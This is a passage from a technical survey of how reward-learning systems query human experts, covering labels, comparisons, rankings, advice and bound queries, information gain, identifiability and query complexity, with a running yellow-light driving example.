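# Relational queries to experts in reward learning

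## Reward learning and the questions an expert can be asked

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns its goal from a person's behaviour or answers, instead of having it fully specified by a programmer. It suits tasks where good performance is easy to recognise but hard to write down. Driving is the standard example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses it as an example of a task where nobody can easily state how to trade off the different things a driver wants.

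The expert is the person who answers the learner's questions, which are called queries. In many experiments, a second program takes the person's place and answers according to a known goal, so that researchers can score the learning exactly. The format of a query determines which answers are possible. In the simplest query, the learner asks for the right action in one situation. In relational and comparative queries, it asks for something broader, such as a rule for a class of situations, a ranking of several options, or the reason behind a preference.

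### A car at a yellow light

*Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Odom and Natarajan, 2016) uses the corner of Seventh Avenue and Broadway to show how few situations one answer from an expert covers. An answer might apply only to a car that is thirty metres from that corner when the light turns yellow.

The state describes the whole situation at one moment, including the car's speed, its distance from the stop line, the colour of the light, how wet the road is and how close the next vehicle is behind. The actions are what the car can do next, such as brake, accelerate or steer. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as those in the ten seconds when the car approaches the light and either stops or goes through. A reward function scores states, actions or whole trajectories by how desirable they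 are. It might subtract a little for each second of delay, more for a hard stop and a great deal for a collision.

Since accelerating saves time now and may cause a crash two seconds later, the immediate reward is a poor guide to the right action. The usual yardstick is the value Q\*(s, a): the total reward the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In symbols,

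Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to treat the problem formally in reinforcement learning settings, and they presented three algorithms for it.

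*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues for learning a reward function instead of simply copying the driver, because a reward function carries over when circumstances change. The rule "brake at thirty metres" is bad guidance on ice, but a learner with a reward that weighs delay against collisions can compute a new policy for those conditions.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A driver who brakes at a yellow light may fear a crash or a fine, or may just dislike rushing. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum mention a degenerate solution, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with anything the driver does. Ramachandran and Amir's learner therefore keeps a probability distribution over candidate rewards instead of trying to find the one correct reward. It treats each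 of the expert's actions as evidence, so the expert need not be infallible.

### How one answer changes a belief

Write θ for a candidate reward function and b(θ) for the probability that the learner currently gives it. The learner puts query q and receives answer a. Its new belief is

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | θ, q).

Each candidate reward's new probability is its old probability times the chance that an expert with that reward would have given this answer, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates so that the results add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it works for any format of query. Only the answer model, which gives the chance of each answer under a given reward, changes from one format to the next.

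Nearly everyone in the field uses the same answer model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a | θ, q) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(a′)).

Here v(a) is the value of answer a under θ, and the sum covers every answer a′ that the format allows. v is the Q\*-value when the query asks for an action, and the total reward of each drive when it asks for a choice between two drives. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the expert answers at random, and mistakes become rarer as β grows. As β goes to infinity, each answer becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as all the others, and the learner discards any candidate reward that violates it.

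Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one formula covers many kinds of feedback. It needs a set of options and a way of translating each option into behaviour. The set is explicit in a comparison, where the expert sees two drives on a screen, and implicit in a demonstration, where it contains all the drives the expert could have made. Hitting the off switch is also a choice, between the drive the car was about to make and one in which it stops. They also derived the exponential form from the modest assumption that the expert's choices are, on average, within some fixed distance of the best. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops in this way.

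In an invented example, the learner considers three kinds of driver at the yellow light. Braking is worth 2 more than accelerating to the cautious driver and 2 less to the hurried driver, while the indifferent driver values both equally. When asked for the right action, the expert replies "brake".

| Candidate reward | Belief before | Chance of "brake" at β = 1 | Belief after, β = 1 | Belief after, β = 3 |
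|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.798 |
| Hurried | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Indifferent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

For β = 1 the three products are 0.352, 0.048 and 0.100. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives the fourth column. The Shannon entropy of the learner's belief, −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), is a standard measure of the learner's uncertainty. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and here it falls from 1.52 bits to 1.14. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in entropy over the answers the expert might give.

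The last column shows why β matters. Suppose the expert is in fact hurried and said "brake" by a slip. At β = 1 the truth keeps a tenth of the belief and can recover. At β = 3 it is down to one part in five hundred. (The scale of the rewards matters just as much, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.)

Researchers have often left β at 1 or used another fixed value for every format. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested how this affects reward learning. They first had the expert give five answers for each of four known rewards, and fitted β to those answers. In simulated grid mazes, the fitted value did about as well as the true one, and clearly better than the default when the expert was very noisy. Setting β too high harmed learning much more than setting it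 too low, so a learner that has to guess β should guess low. They proved part of the reason: after a mistaken answer, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, whereas with a flawless expert the true reward remains a best-fitting candidate at any β.

### Asking where the learner is least sure

Early systems learned from whatever demonstrations they received. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) let the learner pick a state and ask the expert for the right action there, which gives it a state-action label.

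Which state should it pick? Uncertainty about the reward is the wrong measure, because rewards that differ a great deal may still agree on what to do at a given light. Lopes and colleagues looked at uncertainty about the policy. Each candidate reward implies some probability of taking action a in state s. They cut the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins and let μ(k) be the learner's belief that this probability lies in bin k. The score of a state is the entropy of that belief, averaged over the actions:

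H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log μₛₐ(k),

where |A| is the number of actions. At a red light every plausible reward says brake, so all the belief sits in single bins and the score is zero. Now take a yellow light with only two actions, and let half the belief favour certain braking and half certain acceleration. Each action then has its belief split evenly between the top bin and the bottom one, and the score is 1 bit. The learner asks about the yellow light, adds the answer to its data, recomputes its belief, scores all the states again, and goes on like this for as long as the expert has time.

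In the simplest test by Lopes and colleagues, the states were 21 points on a line from −1 to 1, and the reward peaked at 0.15. After seeing the right moves near both ends, the learner asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, closing in on the peak. On a 15 × 15 grid with one unknown goal square, choosing states this way reached the same error with about a third as many labels as choosing them at random. It had no apparent advantage on a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward. Lopes and colleagues explained that when the rewards of different squares are unrelated, an answer about one square gives no information about the others, so choosing questions carefully cannot help much.

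Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) later criticised the entropy score in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using an example with two states. In the first state, the best action is certain but its reward could be 5 or 7. In the second, the best action is uncertain. The entropy of the expert's policy is 1.0 in the first state and 0.86 in the second, so the learner asks about the first, even though it already knows what to do there. The example is a little unfair to the 2009 formula, because it counts two action probabilities that both exceed 0.999 as different outcomes. With, say, ten bins, they would fall into the same one. But the weakness is real when the possible probabilities fall into different bins, as when the learner knows that braking is best but not whether the expert brakes 65 or 85 per cent of the time.

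Bajgar and colleagues found a worse failure in a later, simpler score, the plain entropy of the expert's predicted action. One of their grids has a "jail" square that the agent cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so the entropy stays high however much the learner knows. A learner using this score asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

### What a single label leaves out

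Ties complicate the expert's answer as well as the choice of question. An expert who finds two actions equally good still has to name one. In the worked example, belief in the indifferent driver stayed at 0.20 after the label. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) allows each candidate reward a set of equally good actions per state, but the expert still replies with a single action. The expert's answers can reveal a tie only if the query is repeated. If the same query gets "brake" once and "accelerate" once, belief in indifference rises to 0.37, but an expert who says "brake" both times out of habit never reveals the tie.

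A label also applies to a single state with every detail fixed. The expert said "brake" when the road behind was empty. That label doesn't show whether the answer would have changed with a lorry two metres behind, or whether it holds at the next junction, which is the limitation Odom and Natarajan had in mind. The learner has to make its own assumptions about which states are alike. Without them, as the 10 × 10 grid showed, a label gives information about only one square.

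The label "brake" also leaves out the expert's reason. An expert might brake at Seventh Avenue for fear of a crash or for fear of a fine. These motives would lead to different actions at three in the morning on an empty street with no camera, so the label isn't enough to predict what the expert would do there.

Single labels may not be easy to give. Cui and Niekum argue that people are not used to judging the best action in a single state out of context. For driving, it may be more natural to drive in a simulator for a while than to label unrelated snapshots. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) compared demonstrations with labels, using simulated experts. The learner gained more from one demonstration than from one label, but it gained even more from as many well-chosen labels as the demonstration had steps, nearly nine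 on average. Which is better to ask for depends on how much time and effort each takes the expert, and experiments with simulated experts don't measure this.

### The formats, and two meanings of "relational"

The yellow light gives rise to quite different questions, depending on the format.

| Format | Question at the yellow light | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| State-action label | Thirty metres from Seventh Avenue and Broadway, at this speed, with nobody behind: which action is right? | Brake |
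| Demonstration | Please drive the car from here. | A complete trajectory |
| Advice | In this group of yellow-light states, which actions do you prefer and which should the car avoid? | Prefer braking, avoid accelerating |
| Relational query | Whenever a car nears a yellow light and another vehicle is close behind it, what should the car do? | Prefer keeping speed, avoid braking hard |
| Comparison query | In one clip the car stops hard at the line; in the other it goes through. Which is better? | The first |
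| Ranking query | Put these in order: a hard stop, a gentle stop just over the line, going through at steady speed. | An order of all three |
| Feature query | Does the gap to the vehicle behind matter here? | Yes |

The rows overlap because an expert can answer a relational query with advice. The term "relational query" describes how the question selects its cases. Advice is a type of answer that gives a set of preferred actions and a set of avoided ones. An action may be in neither set. Odom and Natarajan, for example, leave steering out of both because the driver might be preparing to turn right.

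"Relational" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to relations between objects in a situation, such as the lorry being *behind* the car or the car *approaching* the light. A logical description built from such relations covers every situation that fits it, regardless of the particular street or lorry. The word can also refer to relations between the options the expert is judging, such as one drive being *better than* another. A question can be relational in the first sense alone ("what should a car do at a yellow light with a vehicle close behind?"), in the second alone ("which of these two clips is better?"), or in both ("with a vehicle close behind, is going through better than braking hard?"). In this report, "relational query" has the first meaning, and "comparison query" or "ranking query" covers the second.

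## Theory: what an answer can reveal and how much it carries

A query format can fall short in two ways. Its answers may never distinguish between some rewards, however many the learner collects. Or enough answers would distinguish between them, but each carries so little information that the expert gives up long before the learner has enough. A format can have one of these problems without the other.

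### Rewards that labels cannot separate

Odom and Natarajan give a small example of two reward functions that an expert's labels cannot distinguish. An agent has to cross a grid to a goal square. One reward function gives +10 at the goal and −1 in every other square, while the other gives +50 and −2. The best plan under either is the shortest route, so an expert would label each square the same way under both, no matter how many times they labelled the grid.

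Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom is left. Suppose the learner knows every optimal action in every state. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state. The learner's data then fit every reward R for which

E[R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal in s.

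Here s′ is the next state, and Ψ(s) acts as the value of state s under the new reward. Optimal actions must reach that value, and all other actions must fall below it, but the gap can be any size. The label "brake" therefore fits equally well whether accelerating is slightly worse or catastrophic under the reward.

Often it does no harm that several rewards fit the data. Skalse and colleagues propose that a kind of data is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result for that purpose. The data pass this test if the learner only has to act optimally on the same roads, since the same actions are optimal under all the remaining rewards.

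A reward that fits the expert's labels can still fail when the roads change, even though handling such changes was the reason for learning a reward. Suppose braking on a wet road stops the car at the line nine times in ten and sends it into a skid once in ten. A reward of +1 for the stop and −9 for the skid averages zero, as does a reward of 0 for both. Only the average enters Q\*, so labels from the wet road cannot distinguish the two rewards. On ice, where the car skids half the time, the averages are −4 and 0. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the odds of the outcomes differ between training and use, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average in the new environment. The result holds for all data computable from Q-values, including a noisy expert's labels. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the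 action, and not on the outcome.

### What comparing trajectories adds

A clip shows one particular outcome, so an expert can compare the stop with the skid directly. Comparisons can also separate the two grid rewards, provided the learner shows the right clips. For example, the agent might reach the goal after ten steps in one clip and wander for three steps in the other before the clip ends. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of +10 and −1, the totals are −3.0 and −2.7, so the expert prefers the shorter clip. With +50 and −2, the totals are +4.4 and −5.4, so the expert prefers the clip that reaches the goal.

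Complete runs from the starting square would not have worked. If a run ends at the goal after n steps, its total is −10 + 20·0.9ⁿ with the smaller rewards and −20 + 70·0.9ⁿ with the larger ones. The second total is always 3.5 times the first plus 15, so all complete runs rank in the same order under both rewards.

The two grid rewards differ in scale and by potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole run, nearly all of these additions cancel, leaving only a term for the starting state. If that term is the same for every possible start, shaping doesn't change the differences between runs, so comparing complete runs cannot reveal it.

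Skalse and colleagues analyzed the common kinds of data this way. The table gives their results for an unlimited number of answers, ignoring the rewards of steps that can never happen. "Noisy" means the expert follows the exponential answer model with a known β.

| Unlimited answers of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Each state's value, and how far the other actions fall short |
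| Actions chosen by a noisy expert | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least scale and shaping |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete runs | Scale and shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least scale; in some environments, almost everything except the order of the step rewards |
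| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |

### Why mistakes can reveal more than perfect answers

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the expert's error rate depends on how much better one option is. In the answer model with β = 1, an expert picks the better of two clips 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, 88 per cent if it is better by 2, and 95 per cent if it is better by 3. A learner that asks the same question often enough can therefore estimate the gap from the frequency. Such frequencies are cardinal, meaning that they show how much better one option is as well as which is better. A flawless expert picks the better clip every time, whatever the size of the gap, so its answers are ordinal, meaning that they give just the order.

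A ranking of trajectories is enough when every action has a certain outcome, because the learner can pick the best trajectory available. It is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because someone who ranks a safe passage above a stop and a stop above a crash has not said how much risk of a crash they would accept to avoid stopping. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues single out error-free comparisons as a source that may not be enough even to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

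Inferring strength of preference from mistakes requires strong assumptions about the answer model, though. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on endless repetition, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal how strong a preference is. The learner also has to know β, because it affects the answers in the same way as the scale of the rewards.

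### The case for asking how much

The comparisons developers use to train language models usually record which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this omission is a basic flaw in how developers train the models. They proved that no method using only such comparisons can always select the best model from those available.

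The proof uses two models and two prompts. Model A gives the better response to a medical question, and model B to a request for a slogan. One developer cares more about the medical question and wants A, while another cares more about the slogan and wants B. They agree on which response is better for each prompt, so they produce identical comparison data. Any method that uses only this data must choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

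The theorem treats every comparison as error-free, so it does not cover a learner that infers the strength of a preference from how often people make mistakes. Whitfill and Slocum object to that approach separately. Correcting an obvious spelling error and removing dangerous medical advice would both win nearly every comparison, so the frequencies would make them look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, which leaves no frequency to measure. These are good objections, although a learner can partly make up for the lack of repetition by pooling similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the values people put on improvements cluster more tightly than a logistic curve, and they count this against the exponential model. This evidence is weaker, because the model assumes a logistic curve for the error in a single comparison and makes no assumption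 about how the true gaps vary across pairs.

The theorem also does not apply to every kind of ordinal feedback. When a developer chooses between two models, the choice reveals strength of preference, because the developer has to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Comparing two responses to a single prompt never reveals strength of preference. But whole models are hard to compare, and Whitfill and Slocum think a person might take weeks to choose between two.

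Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for a price. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labellers stated how much they would pay to get the better response rather than the worse one. They reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then compared training on the prices with direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model on comparisons. In one experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so the labellers could say directly which model they preferred. The prices led to the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for the comparisons.

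With ordinary training on the full dataset, the results were more mixed. Both methods favoured the better response about equally often (51.6 per cent with prices, 51.1 with comparisons). Prices did better when each case counted in proportion to its price (56.7 against 52.8 per cent) and worse where the responses differed only in style (55.6 against 66.7), as one would expect if prices direct training towards important cases. Nobody in the study actually paid anything, however. The theorem that prices lead to the best model assumes that the prices are exact, that they cover every prompt and pair of responses, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

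Robotics researchers have also asked users how strongly they prefer one path to another. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the user answers on a scale instead of choosing one path.

### Standard gambles and bound queries

Decision analysts have long used the standard gamble to measure strength of preference without asking for a number. Wang and Boutilier use it as their basic question in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. The user chooses between one outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. If the best outcome has a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, a user who takes the certain outcome values it at more than l, and a user who takes the gamble values it at l or less.

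At the yellow light, the best outcome might be getting through safely, the worst might be a crash, and the certain one might be stopping and waiting a minute. An expert who would rather wait than run a 1 per cent risk of crashing values the wait above 0.99. If the same expert would accept a risk of one in a million, the wait is worth at most 0.999999 to them. Each answer narrows the range of possible values, and if l is always the midpoint of that range, seven answers narrow it to 1/128 of its original width.

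The expert's choices determine strength of preference because the options are lotteries. For the same reason, choices between lotteries leave only the reward's scale and shaping undetermined in the results of Skalse and colleagues. The method assumes that the expert weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as expected-utility theory requires.

Regan and Boutilier brought this approach to reward learning in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their learner starts with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each action in each state. It then asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) ≥ b?", with b halfway between the limits, so either answer halves the range. They note that the learner could also pose this question as a standard gamble.

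Their learner doesn't try to find out the whole reward. It tries to limit regret, which is the value lost by following one policy when another would have been better. Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward r. Then

regret(π, r) = maximum over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r).

A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret across all rewards that still fit the answers. The learner follows the minimax regret criterion and picks the policy whose maximum regret is smallest.

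Suppose stopping is worth 5 and going through is worth somewhere between 0 and 8. Compared with the better choice, stopping can lose at most 3 and going through can lose at most 5, so the learner plans to stop. It then asks whether going through is worth at least 4. If the answer is no, stopping is certainly better and the learner needs no more questions, even though the exact value of going through is still unknown. If the answer is yes, going through can lose at most 1 and stopping can still lose 3, so the learner changes its plan. A more cautious learner that compared only the policies' worst values would still stop, since going through might be worth only 4.

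Regan and Boutilier choose the next question by weighting the width of each range by how often the action comes up, either under the current policy or under the rival policy that would cause the most regret. They tried this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the learner needed fewer than 100 questions to find a provably optimal policy and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. By the end, the ranges still had 68 per cent of their original total width. A learner that always asked about the widest range cut this to 16 per cent, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem, about sharing computing resources between servers, the learner reached near-zero regret after asking about only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs. So a learner can leave most of the reward unidentified and still act well, at least when the expert makes no mistakes. The expert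 was a program that knew the true reward, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work.

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* objects that bound queries "can be cognitively difficult to answer". For example, "Is the reward for braking here at least 0.4?" is meaningless to an expert who doesn't know the reward scale. The expert may also confuse immediate reward with long-term value, since a state can seem good only because of where it leads. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this confusion and say that their method does not address it. Recasting the query as a gamble gives the expert a scale but doesn't remove the confusion.

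*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* instead uses comparisons between bundles of rewards. The learner knows the order of the possible rewards, say r₁ < r₂ < r₃, but not their sizes. It sets r₁ to 0 and r₃ to 1 and asks whether getting r₁ and r₃ together is as good as getting r₂ twice. A "yes" means that r₂ is at most 0.5. The learner asks only when the earlier answers don't already settle which bundle is better. These simple choices reveal strength of preference without putting probabilities in the question. But the bundles come from the learner's planning, which computes the expected, discounted number of times each reward occurs, so a real query might compare 2.3 of r₁ and 1.2 of r₃ with 3.5 of r₂. The paper assumes that people find bundles easier and measures only how many queries the learner needs.

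### How many bits an answer can carry

Even when a format can settle everything in the end, an answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits.

| Query | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bound query or standard gamble | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison of two clips | 2 | 1 |
| Label with four actions to choose from | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison of two clips plus one of seven reasons | 14 | 3.8 |
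| Ranking of four clips | 24 | 4.6 |
| Advice on four actions, each one preferred, avoided or neither | 81 | 6.3 |
| Score from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 |

An answer reaches its ceiling only if the learner thought all the possible answers equally likely and the true reward leaves no doubt about which one the expert will give. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use a formula for information gain that shows both conditions:

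I(q) = H(a | q) − E[H(a | θ, q)].

H(a | q) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer to query q. H(a | θ, q) is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the reward θ, which comes entirely from randomness in the expert's choices. E averages this second term over the learner's current belief about θ. Subtracting that average from H(a | q) gives the expected fall in the entropy of the belief. For the label at the yellow light, with three kinds of driver and β = 1, "brake" and "accelerate" are equally likely, so H(a | q) is 1 bit. Subtracting the 0.62 bits due to the expert's randomness gives 0.38 bits, which matches the expected fall in the belief's entropy from 1.52 to 1.14 bits.

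Noise reduces the information in an answer more than one might expect. If the learner is evenly undecided on a comparison and the expert answers correctly 73 per cent of the time, the gain is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits, so the learner needs at least seven such answers to gain one bit. The gain is 0.47 bits at 88 per cent accuracy and 0.72 bits at 95 per cent, but 0.04 bits at 62 per cent. The exponential model gives 73 per cent accuracy for a gap of one and 62 per cent for a gap of one half, so for close options, halving the gap cuts the information to about a quarter.

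A learner that ignores the expert's uncertainty can therefore choose very bad questions. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that wants to know how fast it should reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it tries to split the range in half, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which hardly anyone could tell apart. Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, takes this fault to an extreme. It picks the query whose answer should remove the most probability from the candidate rewards, measured before the learner rescales the rest to add up to one. If the query shows two identical clips, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half, so either answer removes half of the total. Bıyık and colleagues proved that no query with two options can score higher under this rule, even though the information gain here is 1 − 1 = 0.

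They also proved that a learner loses little by picking the best next query each time instead of planning the whole series. With a finite set of queries and exact calculations, it needs about three times as many queries as the best possible series to get 95 per cent of that series' information. The learner can also subtract a penalty from each query's gain, and stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty.

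A count of bits leaves out the time an answer takes and gives equal weight to all information about the reward, whether or not it is useful. For example, a bit that separates rewards of +10 and −1 from rewards of +50 and −2 does not help the agent cross the grid.

### When comparing beats scoring

Asking people for scores can work worse than asking them for comparisons, even though a score can carry much more information and two scores show which item is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, with 100 workers per task. Each worker either gave numbers or chose which of two items had the higher number. Shah and colleagues then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

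Direct comparisons had fewer errors than comparisons worked out from numbers in all seven tasks, so people evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. The error rates were 17 against 46 per cent for distances between cities, 6 against 18 per cent for the areas of circles, and 40 against 46 per cent for counting spelling mistakes.

The remaining question is whether this accuracy makes up for the smaller amount that each comparison can carry. Shah and colleagues assume that each of d items has a true quality, that scores have normally distributed errors with variance σ_c², and that comparisons have normally distributed errors with variance σ_o². The learner collects n answers, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs, and n is large. The best achievable average squared error per item, in the worst case, is then

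- for scoring: dσ_c² / n
- for comparing: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o² / n.

The number κ is at most 1/4, and it shrinks as the possible differences in quality grow relative to the noise. Both errors depend on n and d in the same way, so which format is better depends only on the noise and the range of qualities, not on the budget. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) draws the same conclusion from a later version of the analysis.

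The 2014 theorem is very loose as a practical guide. Its two limits for comparing are at least 400,000 times apart, and most real cases will fall between them. It only guarantees that comparing is better when the scores have at least 80 times the variance of the comparisons. Shah and colleagues sensibly advise collecting a few scores and comparisons on items with known values and measuring the noise in each.

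They also tested the two formats on three of their tasks, with five workers for each format. For city distances, where comparisons had been far more accurate, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of those from scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the error rates were closer, the squared errors were nearly equal (0.358 against 0.350). These results fit the theory and slightly weaken the case for cardinal feedback, because a number that would be more informative if it were exact may be too noisy to help. However, most of these tasks had a factual answer, and someone who can't judge the distance between two cities may still know quite well how much a better response is worth to them.

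The upper bound on the total error also depends on which pairs the learner compares. If it compares all pairs equally often, the bound grows with the square of the number of items. If it compares items within two separate groups and only one pair links the groups, the bound grows with the cube, because the learner must rely on that one pair to judge how the items in one group compare with those in the other.

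### How many questions a learner needs in total

For state-action labels, Melo and Lopes proved that the number of questions can grow very slowly with the number of candidate rewards. If there are N candidates, the chance that their learner has the wrong one after t answers is at most

N(1 − λ)ᵗ,

where λ depends on the expert's noise and on how informative the available questions are. Take two actions, an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, a learner that assumes 80 per cent, and the most favourable value for everything else. Then 99 answers bring the chance of error below 5 per cent for 500 candidates, and 123 answers do the same for 5,000.

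The guarantee has three conditions. First, the learner must overestimate the expert's error rate. Second, any two states must be linked by a chain of states in which at most one candidate changes its recommended action at each step. If the candidates include every possible policy, no such chain exists and the learner has to sample all the states adequately, the same difficulty as on the grid of unrelated rewards. Third, every candidate reward must have exactly one best action in each state.

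This last condition can fail when several actions can be equally good, because λ can then fall to zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Melo and Lopes recover a weaker guarantee, that the learner finds at least one good action in each state. They also remark, without testing it, that the stronger guarantee would return if the learner asked "Is this action optimal here?" instead of "Which action is optimal here?" Every state-action pair then has a yes-or-no answer, so the learner can use existing methods for two-way classification. An expert who finds braking and accelerating equally good can say yes to both. With four actions, however, each answer carries at most 1 bit instead of 2.

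*Reliable Active Apprenticeship Learning* (Hanneke, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the minimum number of label queries for a learner that must ask unless it is certain of the right action. The number depends on the eluder dimension of the set of possible policies. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of states in which the right action in each state is still uncertain after all the earlier answers. The paper also proves nearly matching results for experts who make mistakes.

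*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that has to find the labels of n points and can ask for comparisons as well as labels. If the points lie on a line and all those beyond some threshold are positive, about log₂ n labels are enough, because the learner can keep halving the gap between a negative point and a positive one. Halving no longer works in a plane, where a straight line divides positive from negative. If the points lie on a circle and the line cuts off just one of them, a learner that can ask only for labels may have to ask about every point to find it.

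Comparisons solve the problem in the plane. The learner can now also ask which of two points is closer to the dividing line. It proceeds in rounds:

1. It picks 30 unlabelled points at random and asks for their labels.
2. Using comparisons, it finds the positive point q that is closest to the line.
3. It draws the outline around the positive points and finds q's two neighbours on that outline, p and r.
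4. It labels as positive every point in the cone that starts at q and opens towards p and r.
5. It does the same for the negative points.

Step 4 is safe because p and r are at least as far from the line as q. Moving from q towards either of them never brings a point nearer to the line, so no point in the cone can be on the other side. Each round takes at most 60 questions. With probability at least one half, it labels at least half of the remaining points, so the total number of questions grows only with log n.

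In three or more dimensions this fails in the worst case, and the learner may again need a number of questions proportional to n. Kane and colleagues proved that either of two conditions restores the saving. If each point can be described in a small number of bits, B, the learner needs roughly B log n questions. If there is a margin, meaning that no point lies too close to the boundary, the learner needs roughly d · log(ρ/γ) · log n questions, where d is the number of dimensions, ρ is the largest distance of a point from the origin and γ here is the width of the margin. (Both figures leave out smaller logarithmic factors.) Even a very thin margin is enough, because γ enters the formula only through its logarithm. The number of questions must also depend on d, since a wide margin alone does not help when there are as many dimensions as points.

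For example, suppose an unknown threshold rule divides all the strings of N zeros and ones. The learner may need all 2ᴺ answers with labels alone, but needs only roughly N² with comparisons. For N = 20, that is about a million answers compared with 400 times some logarithmic factors.

These proofs assume that both kinds of answer are free of error. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the exponential saving to noisy experts, given a margin and a set of possible rules with finite inference dimension. Finite inference dimension means that any large enough set of points contains at least one whose label can be inferred from the answers about the others. The saving holds even if some comparisons are so close that the expert's answer is nearly random.

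Kane and colleagues chose comparisons as queries because a person can plausibly judge them. Allowing any yes-or-no question would let the learner halve the set of candidates every time, but they reject this because people have to answer the questions. They cite experiments from 1992 in which an overly rich set of questions worked badly.

The closest match in reward learning is a reward that is a weighted sum of a drive's features. "Is this drive acceptable?" then corresponds to a label, and "Which of these two drives is better?" to a comparison. A state-action label is different because the best action depends on everything that may follow it. It would take a separate proof to show that adding comparisons to state-action labels brings the same exponential saving.

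## Simulated experts: one answer for a group of situations

A learner can also get more from an answer by applying it to many states at once. The best-known method for doing this grew out of a simpler one, in which the expert gives advice without being asked. *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice* (Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues, 2013) combines such advice with demonstrations. A demonstrator performs the task, perhaps badly, and an expert then names actions to prefer and actions to avoid in particular states. The same person can play both roles, since someone who drives carelessly may still give good advice when they have time to think.

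### Advice as a constraint on the reward

The advice for state j requires every preferred action to be worth at least as much as every avoided one:

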